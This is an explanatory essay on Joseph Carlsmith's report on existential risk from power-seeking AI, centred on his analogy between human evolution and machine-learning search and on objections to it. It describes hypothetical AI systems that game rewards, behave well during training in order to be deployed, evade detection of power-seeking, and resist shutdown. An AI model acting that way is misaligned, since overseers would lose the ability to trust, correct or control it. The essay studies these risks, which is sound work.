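# The appeal to human evolution in Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI

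## The report and its six-premise argument

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021) examines the worry that people will build AI systems that plan in pursuit of goals, that some of these systems will have goals nobody intended, and that in pursuing them they will permanently take power away from humans. In April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised it to above 10%. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not humans go extinct.

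One of Carlsmith's reasons for expecting unintended goals in AI systems comes from human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, yet people want other things, and many use birth control. The comparison fills little more than a paragraph of the report, and its role depends on the surrounding argument.

### Origin, purpose and versions

Carlsmith wrote the report for the "Worldview Investigations" project at Open Philanthropy, where he worked. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk, among other causes. He announced the draft on the Effective Altruism Forum on April 28, 2021, in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he described its views as rough, unstable and his own rather than the institution's. He also writes that the people he talks to most about these issues are mostly people who already worry about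 them, and that he expects this to bias his thinking in ways he can't easily correct.

When a commenter on the report's announcement doubted that a six-step argument with a probability on each step would yield much insight, Carlsmith replied that his aim was humbler. He wanted to formulate and evaluate an existing argument that he and others took seriously and that already attracted a lot of resources. He also wanted to attach informal numbers to it so that readers could say which step they disagreed with.

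Earlier writers had often relied on a very fast jump in AI capabilities, on systems that repeatedly improve themselves, or on a single system that comes to dominate the world. Carlsmith puts less weight on these scenarios. He also tries to avoid assuming that an AI system maximizes a utility function, which gives each outcome a single numerical score.

On December 16, 2021, Carlsmith published the reviews that Open Philanthropy had commissioned, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and he added to the collection until October 2023. In March 2022 he summarized the argument in a talk for Harvard Effective Altruism. The higher estimate dates from May 2022, when he added a note giving the new overall figure but did not change his 2021 numbers for the individual premises. He posted the report on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022 and revised it there in August 2024.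 He also prepared a version less than half as long for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism* and announced it in March 2023 in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad later called Carlsmith's version "a leading formulation" of the argument from power-seeking. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps the review's claims onto Carlsmith's premises.

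### The six premises

All six premises concern the period up to 2070. Carlsmith chose that date because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether the claims hold up. In plain words, they are:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build "APS systems", which are AI systems with advanced capabilities that plan in pursuit of objectives and understand what power would do for them.
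2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, and together they will cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
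5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first is conditional on the ones before it. So the number that Carlsmith attaches to premise 4 is his answer to a question with a lot already built into it: supposing that APS systems are feasible, that people have strong reasons to build them, and that the safe ones are much harder to build, how likely is it that deployed systems do damage on this scale? In symbols, the chance that all six premises hold is

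P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5),

where the bar means "given". Carlsmith's 5% is the product of his six numbers.

The human example serves premise 3, the alignment-difficulty premise. That premise is a comparison, and much depends on its last clause. If designers couldn't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, Carlsmith would expect companies to have trouble making profitable house-cleaning robots, rather than a lot of robots killing people's cats. The argument requires a system that is useful enough, and apparently well-behaved enough, that somebody wants to deploy it, but that is still liable to seek power afterwards. A proof that alignment is hard in some absolute sense would not be enough to establish this.

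### The basic terms

"APS" stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It doesn't have to be good at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together.

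Planning, in Carlsmith's sense, means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. His standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, also qualifies, but a thermostat doesn't. Carlsmith does not require a system to contain an explicit formula for its objective. The system only has to do something close enough to planning for observers to predict its behavior by assuming that it plans.

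AlphaGo lacks the remaining property, strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. A strategically aware system's model of the world includes the consequences of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. It could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans.

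"Misaligned behavior" is behavior that the designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. Carlsmith contrasts this with incompetence. If an AI system sets out to make money on the stock market and buys a share that then falls, its designers did not intend the loss, but its objective was fine. Misaligned behavior is more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to separate the two kinds of failure and relies on the intuitive distinction.

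He then distinguishes two standards. A *fully aligned* system shows no misaligned behavior in response to any input that the laws of physics and the basic conditions of our universe allow, however unlikely. A *practically aligned* system shows none on the inputs it will in fact receive. An input here is information that arrives through the channels the system's designers intended, so rewriting the system's internals doesn't count, just as a soldier's loyalty need not survive arbitrary brain surgery. Full alignment guarantees practical alignment, but a system can be practically aligned merely because it never receives an input that would trigger misaligned behavior.

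Because Carlsmith is concerned with power, he defines two narrower terms. A system is *fully PS-aligned* (PS stands for power-seeking) if no physically possible input leads it to seek power in misaligned ways, and *practically PS-aligned* if none of the inputs it actually receives does so. In his example, an AI system runs an electrical grid that its designers intend to supply towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives makes it send power only to town A during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and may badly harm people in town B. But the system doesn't hack into other computers to plan its deliveries to town A, or resist when engineers try to take back the grid. It is therefore not fully aligned, and not practically aligned either if such a storm ever occurs, but it could still be fully PS-aligned.

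Carlsmith doesn't expect many advanced systems to stay in that position. He adopts the instrumental convergence hypothesis, under which an APS system that makes plans in pursuit of problematic objectives will by default also seek power on at least some possible inputs, because power helps with almost any objective. He treats this as an empirical claim that could be false, and he lists it among the places where his abstractions might mislead.

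### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection occurs when members of a population differ from one another, offspring inherit some of the differences through their genes, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Genes that help their carriers reproduce then become more common from one generation to the next. Biologists call success in passing on genes *genetic fitness*. Over enough generations, this process can produce eyes, wings and brains without a designer. It can also shape what animals want. If a taste for ripe fruit leads to better-fed parents and more surviving young, the taste spreads, even if the animals have no idea of reproduction and no wish to reproduce.

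Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network is in essence a very large formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters, of which there may be billions. An image or a passage of text goes in as a string of numbers, and other numbers come out. The designers choose a *loss*, a measure of how far the outputs fall short on a set of training examples. A program then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. Written out, one step is

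θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old)),

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the step. After a great many repetitions, a network that began by producing noise may translate French or play a strong game of Go. (Where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, the steps go towards higher reward instead of lower loss.) The designers choose the loss and the training examples, but they do not write a goal into the parameters. Training leaves behind whatever arrangement of parameters happened to bring the loss down, and quite different arrangements can do that equally well.

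Carlsmith relies on evolution and machine learning both being forms of "search", his word for methods that find systems scoring well on some evaluation criteria without directly controlling the systems' objectives. In evolution the criterion is genetic fitness, and in machine learning it is the loss or the reward. The two processes still differ, since natural selection acts on a population of organisms that live and die, while gradient descent usually makes repeated small edits to a single network.

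### Where evolution enters the argument

In discussing alignment, Carlsmith divides the designers' task in two. They have to make an APS system whose objectives don't lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, and then restrict the system to those inputs. The larger the set, the less they depend on that restriction. He considers ways to control a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. The main passage on evolution falls under objectives, in section 4.3.1.2, "Problems with search".

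"Problems with proxies", the section just before "Problems with search", deals with a more familiar kind of failure, in which designers reward something that only roughly tracks what they want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, trainers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. In "Problems with search", Carlsmith supposes instead that the criteria capture the intended behavior perfectly. He argues that the resulting system may still end up with other objectives, which correlated with good scores during training but lead to unintended behavior elsewhere. His first example is humans, who were selected for passing on their genes but want other things. He attributes the example to others ("Some think of human evolution as an example") and says that a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and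 colleagues was the main inspiration for the discussion.

Even if the evolution example is a good one, it doesn't establish the alignment-difficulty premise by itself. It illustrates a process producing agents whose objectives don't match the selection criterion. To get from there to power-seeking, Carlsmith needs instrumental convergence. He also needs the power-seeking to occur on inputs that deployed systems will actually receive, since premise 3 is about practical PS-alignment. His best guess is that full PS-alignment will be very difficult, especially if developers keep building AI systems by search. He finds practical PS-alignment much harder to judge, because it depends on what a particular system can do and what situations it encounters.

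Carlsmith also brings up evolution in his introduction, where he notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans. In his discussion of incentives, he warns that AI may need less planning than the human case suggests, but he also mentions evolution-like training as a possible route to APS systems. He later replies to critics who attribute human power-seeking to our particular evolutionary history. In footnotes, he mentions that natural selection produced planners like us and that simulated organisms evolved to "play dead" when a researcher tested them.

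## The human example: people were selected for passing on genes but want other things

Carlsmith says the ways developers control an AI system's objectives may change over time. Developers can write an objective into the code by hand or, as is more common now, shape it through training signals from an algorithm or from human feedback and demonstrations. In the future, they may be able to edit a network's parameters directly, or state an objective in English and have the system pursue it in the sense they meant. He brings up these possibilities because people sometimes describe alignment as the task of spelling out everything humans value, and he thinks the core problem doesn't depend on any one method. But he finds two difficulties that affect many of the methods, and the human example illustrates only one.

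### Proxies and search

The problem with proxies arises when designers reward something that is only correlated with what they want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers used human feedback to train a system to grasp an object, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be grasping it. In another, the reward for picking up apples in a simulated environment depended on the positions of certain blocks, and the agent learned to tamper with the blocks. People similarly breed cobras when officials pay for dead ones to reduce the number of live ones, and railroad builders paid by the mile lay track that nobody needs.

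Carlsmith connects the problem to one of the main reasons people want advanced AI, its ability to find solutions they wouldn't think of. If designers don't know how a system will reach its objective, and the objective leaves out some of what they care about, they will have trouble predicting when it will meet the objective in ways they don't want. The obvious remedy is to measure what they care about more accurately. Carlsmith expects human feedback to play a key role in this and allows that feedback may be enough. But people can only rate what they can see and understand, and a capable system might earn high ratings by hiding information from the raters or by changing their preferences.

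In his discussion of search, Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that designers have a perfect measure for selecting systems. Even then, the systems that score well may pursue another goal that happened to correlate with high scores during selection.

One way to tell the problems apart is by how the unwanted behavior scores. The boat drives in circles because doing so earns an excellent score, so the designers need to change what they are scoring. When the trouble comes from search, the system earned its good scores by doing what the designers wanted, but it later does something that would have scored badly if anyone had still been scoring it. In that case, the designers had the right criterion but lacked control over what goal the system pursued.

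Whether a failure comes from a bad proxy or a problem with search depends on where the objective came from, as an experiment with simulated mating illustrates. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, let agents in an evolving population decide when to reproduce. The agents also learned during their lives from a reward based on energy, and they lost interest in mating. When the researchers added a reward for the mating action itself, this stopped happening. The loss of interest resembles birth control, but it is a case of a bad proxy because the researchers wrote the energy reward and could fix the problem by rewriting it. If selection had made the agents want energy without anyone choosing that goal, the same loss of interest would have been a problem with search.

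This distinction can be easy to miss because Carlsmith also uses "proxy" for the goals that a system picks up through search. Officials in the cobra case choose a proxy and give it to somebody, whereas nobody chose the proxies in the human case. Both problems can also occur together, when search uses a flawed criterion and produces a system that doesn't care even about that criterion.

### The argument from search, step by step

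Carlsmith makes the argument in a few paragraphs of prose and doesn't number its steps. It can be set out like this:

1. Developers build many AI systems by search. They keep what scores well on their evaluation criteria, and they don't set the systems' objectives directly.
2. Search responds to how candidates perform under the conditions of selection, and candidates with different objectives can perform equally well there.
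3. So even if the criteria fully capture the intended behavior, search may produce a system with some other objective that went along with good scores.
4. On other inputs, pursuing that objective can mean doing things that the designers did not intend.
5. A system that does so is misaligned, because the trouble lies in its objectives and not in a lack of skill.
6. Developers who rely on search will therefore find it harder to make systems practically PS-aligned than they would if they could control objectives directly.

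Carlsmith leaves the second step mostly implicit, but it explains how a perfect criterion can fail to help. Write s(a, x) for the score of system a on input x, and T for the set of inputs that developers use in selection. To call the criterion perfect is to say that, for every possible x, s(a, x) is high exactly when a behaves as intended on x. But the search only compares candidates by a total such as

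S(a) = Σ s(a, x), summed over the inputs x in T.

If two systems have the same total, the search has no basis for choosing between them, even if one would behave terribly on an input outside T. The criterion would give the correct result on that input, but nobody applies it there.

So far this would be true of any system that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions, including one that simply becomes incompetent. The argument requires that the system stay competent and use its competence for the wrong thing, which is why the fifth step is about objectives. Without instrumental convergence, a system with odd objectives might still be only a nuisance.

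The third and fourth steps are claims only that something may or can happen. One good example is enough to support such claims, and the human case serves as that example. Carlsmith discusses separately how often it happens.

Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to create agents that pass on their genes, and who runs a training process similar to evolution, for example by letting agents that don't pass on their genes die out. Humans, who want other things, are an example of what this designer might end up with. Because the intentions belong to the imagined designer, the example works even though evolution has none. The framing also limits what the example can prove, because this designer uses only selection and never looks inside the agents or corrects them along the way. Whether people who train neural networks are in a similar position depends on the differences between evolution and gradient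 descent.

Much of the material comes from Evan Hubinger. Carlsmith cites a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues for the human example, and the maze case below comes from a 2020 piece by Hubinger. The point that simple goals are easier to learn comes from a podcast on which Carlsmith believes he heard Hubinger make it. But Carlsmith says he does not assume the 2019 paper's "specific set-up". His version requires only his fairly loose notion of planning and a process that selects systems for their scores without directly controlling their objectives. This makes it harder to dismiss his version by rejecting a technical detail of the 2019 paper, but it also means he can't simply borrow conclusions that depend on such details.

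### People, genes and birth control

Carlsmith lists avoiding bodily harm, having sex and securing social status among the things people want. In ancestral conditions, people who managed these things tended to leave more descendants, so selection favored the desires for them. People now also pursue the same things in ways that don't lead to more descendants. Couples use birth control, and some people stay childless to further their careers, so their desire for status keeps them from reproducing.

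The example fits the steps well. The imagined designer's criterion was exactly right, and people who use birth control do so because they know it prevents pregnancy. Many people badly want children, but even this is a desire for children rather than for copies of their genes.

A biologist on the pill may fully understand natural selection, but that gives her no particular reason to want what it favored. Carlsmith makes a similar point about AI in his discussion of proxies, where he argues that a system intelligent enough to know what its designers meant might still not pursue it. Systems will probably come to understand the intended objective as they become more capable, he says, and the hard part is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. He credits this point to Toby Ord and illustrates it with sophisticated agents trained to get bananas in an environment where success requires modeling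 human beings. The agents might come to understand what people mean by "aligned behavior" better than people do, and might even behave that way as long as people gave them bananas for it, but they would still be after the bananas.

People disagree about whether the human case counts as a failure. The post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats it as a success because human genes have multiplied far beyond those of a typical great ape species. This objection makes little difference to the third step in the argument, because genes can spread widely among people who don't care about spreading them. It is a stronger objection to inferring from the mismatch that the result must be very bad for the designer.

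### Agents that starved among the trees

Carlsmith also cites a computer simulation in which agents evolved in a world where trees sheltered them from predators. The agents became so attracted to trees that, after reproductive age, they starved to death rather than leave them. He says in a footnote that he relies on the description in Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* and has not investigated the experiments. Fuller accounts of the experiments partly support and partly weaken his argument.

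In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur if natural selection were the only feedback. They let populations evolve in a simulated world and found that learning and evolution together did better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

The agents inherited two small neural networks, which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe in the course of rebuilding the simulation. An *evaluation network* turns what the agent senses into a single number for how good its situation is, and this network never changes during the agent's life. An *action network* chooses the agent's moves. It starts from inherited settings but changes with experience, using the signal

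r = E(now) − E(one step earlier),

where E is the output of the evaluation network. If the agent's situation seems to have improved, it becomes more likely to repeat the move it just made in similar circumstances, and if things seem worse, less likely. So the agent never learns from reproduction. It learns from an inborn sense of how things are going, and natural selection shapes that sense only by determining which agents leave offspring. In the rebuilt world, an agent in a tree is invisible to predators but can't move until it climbs down.

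Shah's (2020) review, which has the same title as Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, reproduces the book's passage about the trees. Christian reports that the experimenters ran their world for seven million time steps. Agents that liked being near trees could hide there from predators, so they survived, and later generations inherited the liking. Over its life, each agent got better at finding trees and staying near them, until it stopped leaving, ran out of food and starved. Ackley called this "tree senility". Because it always happened after reproductive age, selection never acted against it, and huge societies of tree-loving agents flourished.

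Christian's account makes a stronger case than Carlsmith's one-sentence version because it includes learning. Carlsmith says only that a strong attraction to trees evolves. In Christian's account, the inborn reward stays the same for the agent's whole life and was ideal for an agent that wasn't very skilled at pursuing it. The agent dies because it becomes too good at obtaining the reward, even though its environment hasn't changed. This makes Christian's account more relevant to worries about AI systems becoming more capable.

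The timing of the starvation weakens Carlsmith's example, however. If an agent has already had all the offspring it will ever have, starving to death does not reduce its genetic fitness (leaving aside any help it might give its young). The starvation would therefore not trouble a designer who wanted agents to pass on their genes. It would trouble one who wanted them to live long lives, but her mistake would be selecting for reproduction as a proxy for long life. Birth control is different because it does reduce the number of descendants. The starving agents do show that selection for reproduction can produce creatures that care about something else, which is the third step in the argument. They are weaker evidence for the fourth step, in which the goal leads to behavior that the designer did not intend.

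How much weaker it is depends on what "reproductive age" meant in the simulation. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version, an agent needs 60 of a possible 100 units of energy to reproduce, and reproducing uses 50. They list no upper age limit. If the original world worked the same way, an agent that starved in a tree lost offspring it could still have had, but too late in life for selection to have much effect. That would make the case more like birth control.

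The experiment is also old and hard to check. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo criticize the original paper for providing no code, omitting the learning rates and many other settings, and reporting no statistical tests. They ran their own version 4,000 times for each type of agent and measured how long populations lasted before dying out. With neural networks like the original ones, populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 837 for evolution alone, and 864 for agents that moved at random. This agrees with the original finding that the combination works best. But they stopped every run at 2,000 steps, a tiny fraction of seven million, so their averages don't show whether well-adapted agents eventually starve among the trees. The evidence for that is still the experimenters' own description, as Christian relays it.

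Littman told Christian that some agents in the same world approached food only when it lay to the north of them. When the experimenters repaired such gaps in the agents' rewards, the agents became so good at eating that they ate themselves to death. Kevin Kelly tells a similar story in the "Artificial Evolution" chapter of *Out of Control*. Ackley edited the genes of successful agents to make them exploit resources they had been ignoring. The edited agents did very well as individuals, but their populations were always smaller than the naturally evolved ones, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. Both stories suggest that the evolved goals worked as a set, with some flaws making up for others, so a designer who looked inside such an agent and corrected an obvious defect might make things worse.

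### The maze and the green arrow

The third case involves machine learning rather than evolution. Suppose developers use gradient descent to train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system might learn to look for the exit or for the green arrow, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. If the arrow were then moved away from the exit, a system that had learned to look for the arrow would skillfully navigate the maze to reach it.

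Carlsmith's maze example is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that trained systems behave this way. It shows that the argument doesn't depend on populations, inheritance or death. It also isolates the problem with search better than the trees do. Reaching the exit is exactly what the developers want, the system earns perfect scores by doing it, and the later behavior would clearly score badly. Such a system has no strategic awareness and would presumably be harmless. The maze shows how a goal can go wrong, but Carlsmith needs the rest of his argument to show why that would be dangerous.

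This case is also easy to fix, because the developers could include some mazes with the arrow in the wrong place, where the two goals would earn different scores. But they would first have to suspect the arrow, just as the imagined designer of human beings would have had to think of contraception, and a realistic training set may contain many things that always accompany success.

### How often search should go wrong

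Carlsmith calls the frequency of such problems "an open empirical question". He then gives three considerations that "make the possibility salient", with qualifications.

Carlsmith first argues that a goal that correlates with the selection criteria may be simpler than the criteria, and so easier to learn, especially if the criteria are complex. To care about passing on its genes as such, an animal would need to represent that concept and then adopt it as a goal. Humans had no concept of genes until very recently. It seems much easier to evolve an animal whose goals reflect how much injury, sex, power and knowledge matter to its reproduction. Carlsmith adds that starting with cognitively sophisticated agents might help.

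That parenthesis could matter a good deal, because a system that already has the relevant concept doesn't need to build it. Human desires took shape long before anyone had heard of genes, so the fact that people now understand genes and still don't care much about spreading them doesn't show what happens when selection acts on agents that already understand the criterion. Finding that out would require watching selection act on such agents for many generations, and very few generations of people have known about genes. The human example therefore supports the point about simplicity for minds that start without the concept, but it provides little evidence about minds that start with it.

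Speed of feedback may also favor the wrong goals. If success at the real objective comes rarely or late, an agent that pursues something with quicker returns has an advantage. Christian has a good example from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, which is also among the passages Shah reproduces. Skinner and his colleagues wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl and planned to give it food when it swiped at the ball. The pigeon never did, so they had nothing to reward. They then rewarded anything remotely like a swipe, at first just looking at the ball, and within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball around the box.

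Carlsmith's example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must find keys and leave each level. This takes a long series of correct steps, and a system rewarded only for completing the whole series gets too little feedback to learn from. Designers can help by adding a reward that resembles curiosity, which the system gets for finding sensory data it can't predict very well. The example shows that pursuing a substitute for the intended goal can be the better way to learn. But people designed and added the curiosity reward, so the example doesn't show that search will find such substitutes on its own.

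Evolution is better evidence here than the video game. An animal can't find out within its own lifetime how many descendants it will have. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that for learning to serve an animal's reproduction, the animal must have some innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its fitness, and that this "motivation system" must evolve along with the behavior. Their example is pain, since much of what hurts an animal also reduces its chances of reproducing. In Kelly's *Out of Control*, Ackley describes looking for the least informative teacher possible and thinking he had found it in death. An animal that could learn only from dying would never learn anything, so selection favors animals with a quicker signal to learn from. Carlsmith attaches no separate caveat to this consideration, but it is already conditional, because substitutes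 have less of an advantage when the real objective gives quick and plentiful feedback, as it does in many training tasks.

The last consideration is that a system may behave well for the wrong reason. Suppose a system understands its situation well enough to know that doing well in training leads to deployment, and that deployment brings more power in the world. Since power helps with many objectives, a system with almost any of them has a reason to do well in training. Only a few objectives involve valuing good behavior for itself. Developers who select for good behavior may therefore be more likely to get a system that behaves well as a means to something else. Carlsmith quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who similarly argued that many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrower target.

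Human evolution gives no example of this. Our ancestors didn't raise children in order to pass a test, and they had no idea that any selection was going on. The consideration therefore has to stand on its own, and it rests on a kind of counting that is easier to assess in symbols. Let O* be the intended objective, let O₁, O₂ and so on be the others, and let G be good behavior in training. The odds that a well-behaved system has one of the other objectives are

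[P(O₁) P(G | O₁) + P(O₂) P(G | O₂) + …] ÷ [P(O*) P(G | O*)],

where P(O) is the chance that training would produce objective O before anyone selects for good behavior. The argument draws attention to the number of terms on top. But a thousand objectives can add up to very little if training hardly ever produces any of them, so the count alone doesn't settle the odds.

Carlsmith's main qualification concerns the other factor, P(G | O). The agents that perform best may be the ones that care about the criteria for their own sake, especially once they are sophisticated enough to understand them. An employee who loves the work may do it better than one who is waiting for a promotion. If so, strong selection for top performance would favor the intended objective, even if there were many rival objectives. He doesn't say how likely he thinks this is.

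He also points out that developers need not accept whatever selection produces. They could search for inputs that expose a bad objective, or learn to read a system's objectives from its internal states. The first technique would work on the maze-solver, since a single misplaced arrow would reveal its objective. It seems less promising for a system that behaves well in order to be deployed, because that system has reason to behave well whenever it recognizes a test. Carlsmith says elsewhere that a sufficiently sophisticated agent might notice the difference between training and deployment. Reading the system's objectives from its internal states would avoid this problem, if developers could do it reliably.

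Carlsmith concludes only that making systems robustly PS-aligned in practice "seems harder" if developers have to search for systems that meet some external criteria and have little direct control over their objectives. He adds that much of contemporary machine learning fits this description. He attributes the human example to others, but his caution seems to be about the comparison, since he states the facts about human motives flatly in his own voice a few lines later. In a footnote to his introduction, he calls the analogies between evolution and current machine learning "somewhat sobering". He does not claim here that search usually produces the wrong objectives, or that it will do so in APS systems.

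The argument does narrow the options for making systems safe. Carlsmith considers giving AI systems only short-term objectives, since a system whose objective covers only the next hour has little use for power that takes years to build up. But developers would have to instill that objective, and if they do it by search, they again can't be sure which objective the system has. He sees the same difficulty with objectives that penalize high-impact actions or rule out lying. He also expects some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps, to produce longer-term objectives by default. Still, he thinks short-sightedness may be one of the easier properties to aim for, because it is a coarse feature of an objective, and developers may be able to produce it or check for it without getting everything else right.

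## Whether the human example carries over to machine learning

Carlsmith connects humans to AI systems through one similarity, which is that evolution and much of machine learning both select on an external standard, with little direct control over objectives. He doesn't list this as a separate premise, but his argument depends on it, because the human example would otherwise be evidence only about humans.

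Humans are a counterexample to the hopeful idea that selecting hard enough on a perfect standard must produce agents that care about that standard. This is true however much gradient descent differs from evolution. But one counterexample can be very weak evidence about what usually happens. To judge whether machine learning is likely to have the same result, we need to know why humans didn't come to care about the standard evolution selected for, and whether the same cause is present in machine learning.

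Write S for selection of this kind, D for everything else that is true of how developers train AI systems, and M for the outcome in which a system's objectives don't match the standard. The human case shows that

P(M | S) > 0.

The claim that mismatched objectives are the default in AI requires a high probability of mismatch given search and the specific conditions of machine learning, including every way it differs from evolution. Carlsmith concludes only that relying on search makes practical PS-alignment harder. That requires only that mismatch be more likely under search than under direct control, and it could still be fairly rare.

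### A single case

In the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a pessimist named Doomimir says he keeps bringing up human evolution because it is the only example anyone has of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence inside it. He admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but he doesn't think the differences affect the lesson.

Human evolution is worth studying, but a single case gives little reason to be confident about what it implies. Laplace's rule of succession roughly shows how little. If something has happened k times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no trials, that is 1/2. After one trial that produced a mismatch, the chance of another is 2/3. So even someone who treats AI training and human evolution as the same kind of trial should only move from 1/2 to 2/3, and the dispute is largely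 about whether they are the same kind.

Counting other animals doesn't strengthen the human example much. Natural selection also produced squirrels and octopuses, and presumably none of them wants to spread its genes as such. But the human example is already limited because people evolved without any concept of genes, and squirrels couldn't have had one.

### Developers can steer, and evolution wasn't trying to

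Carlsmith himself raises the most obvious difference, which is that humans will be able to control many aspects of the processes they use to build intelligent agents. In a footnote to this point in his introduction, he calls the analogy with evolution "somewhat sobering" and adds that whether such control will be enough to get the outcomes people want is a substantially further question. When he discusses power-seeking, he allows that training APS systems out of it may not be very hard if developers are actively trying, and notes that evolution was not trying to do this.

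The AI researcher Quintin Pope emphasized this difference in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had used people's taste for ice cream as an example of a desire that evolution did not select for. Pope replied that there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so natural selection could not have acted against a desire for it. Developers who find an AI system doing something they don't want can penalize it.

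Developers have a real advantage over evolution because they can invent new situations and add them to the training set, whereas evolution worked only with the situations that happened to arise. They can also stop, examine what they have made and start again. But they can only add situations they think of and penalize behavior they recognize as bad. Carlsmith expects training to select strongly against *observable* power-seeking, which a system could avoid either by not seeking power or by seeking it undetected.

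He also considers whether training could shape a system's thinking as well as its behavior, so that it never considers plans that involve seizing power. Ben Garfinkel, whom he thanks for comments, suggested a human parallel. People rarely consider plans that involve murder, perhaps because society has successfully reinforced the rule against it. Carlsmith isn't reassured, because murder seldom serves a person's aims anyway, so people lose little by never thinking about it. He expects that people whose aims it did consistently serve would consider it much more often. Unlike most people, an APS system with problematic objectives would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was well able to notice. Carlsmith thinks training might achieve this, but it strikes him as "a delicate dance".

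Steering would matter less if developers could ensure that a deployed system only encountered the kinds of situations it was trained on. Carlsmith thinks this would be ideal but probably can't be done, especially with strategically aware systems. The world changes after training ends, partly because of the system's own actions.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because people steer both training and breeding. Breeding seems a better comparison than evolution to people who have kept dogs, since breeders select for temperament on purpose and often get it.

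But breeders also choose animals by how they look and behave, without setting what the animals want. A dog that never bites in front of the breeder may still bite a stranger. So breeding, like evolution, fits Carlsmith's description of search, but it suggests that a search can go much better when someone directs it.

### Genomes, brains and networks

Pope's deeper objection is that natural selection changes genomes, while gradient descent changes the network itself. A genome builds a brain that learns during one lifetime, and most of what the brain learns is lost when the person dies. Developers, by contrast, keep what a network has learned. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope estimates that a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes, assuming two updates per second and 20-year generations.

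Natural selection acts on genomes, according to how many offspring their owners leave, but a person's brain depends on both their genome and the environment they grow up in. A person born today has nearly the same genome as a distant ancestor but grows up in a different environment, and so develops a different brain. When developers test an AI system in new conditions, by contrast, they give new inputs to the same network they trained. Pope therefore says that ancestral and modern humans are two different "training runs". Comparing them is not like comparing one system's behavior before and after deployment, so he concludes that the human mismatch is no evidence of misalignment in AI.

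Looking within a single life probably doesn't rescue the comparison. Many women who had grown up before the contraceptive pill existed began taking it when it went on sale in the 1960s, so the same brains did meet a new option. But they probably wanted much the same things as before, and the pill changed how closely getting those things was tied to having children. Their brains had learned from pleasure, pain, affection and approval, never from a count of descendants, so taking the pill wasn't a mistake by the signals that had trained them. I think Pope is right that the gap between human desires and genetic fitness already existed, and that birth control only made it visible.

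Pope considers learning within a lifetime a much more informative comparison for AI than evolution. In this comparison, inborn rewards correspond to the training signal and a person's values to the result of training. People look less alarming this way, but they still don't care only about the rewards. Many would refuse a drug they expected to feel wonderful, because they care about their families or their work. The new analogy therefore still supports, in a milder form, the general idea that training on a signal needn't produce an agent that wants the signal.

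The objection to the human example also applies to the agents that starved among the trees, since they too learned during their lives from inborn rewards. Carlsmith's maze example is different, because gradient descent directly trains the system that later chases the green arrow.

Pope argues that what happens in one process is evidence about another only if the same cause operates in both. He imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn nothing from its safety record. Pope says an AI developer would repeat evolution's failure only if it created an inner learner whose own training signal didn't include human values, gave that learner billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

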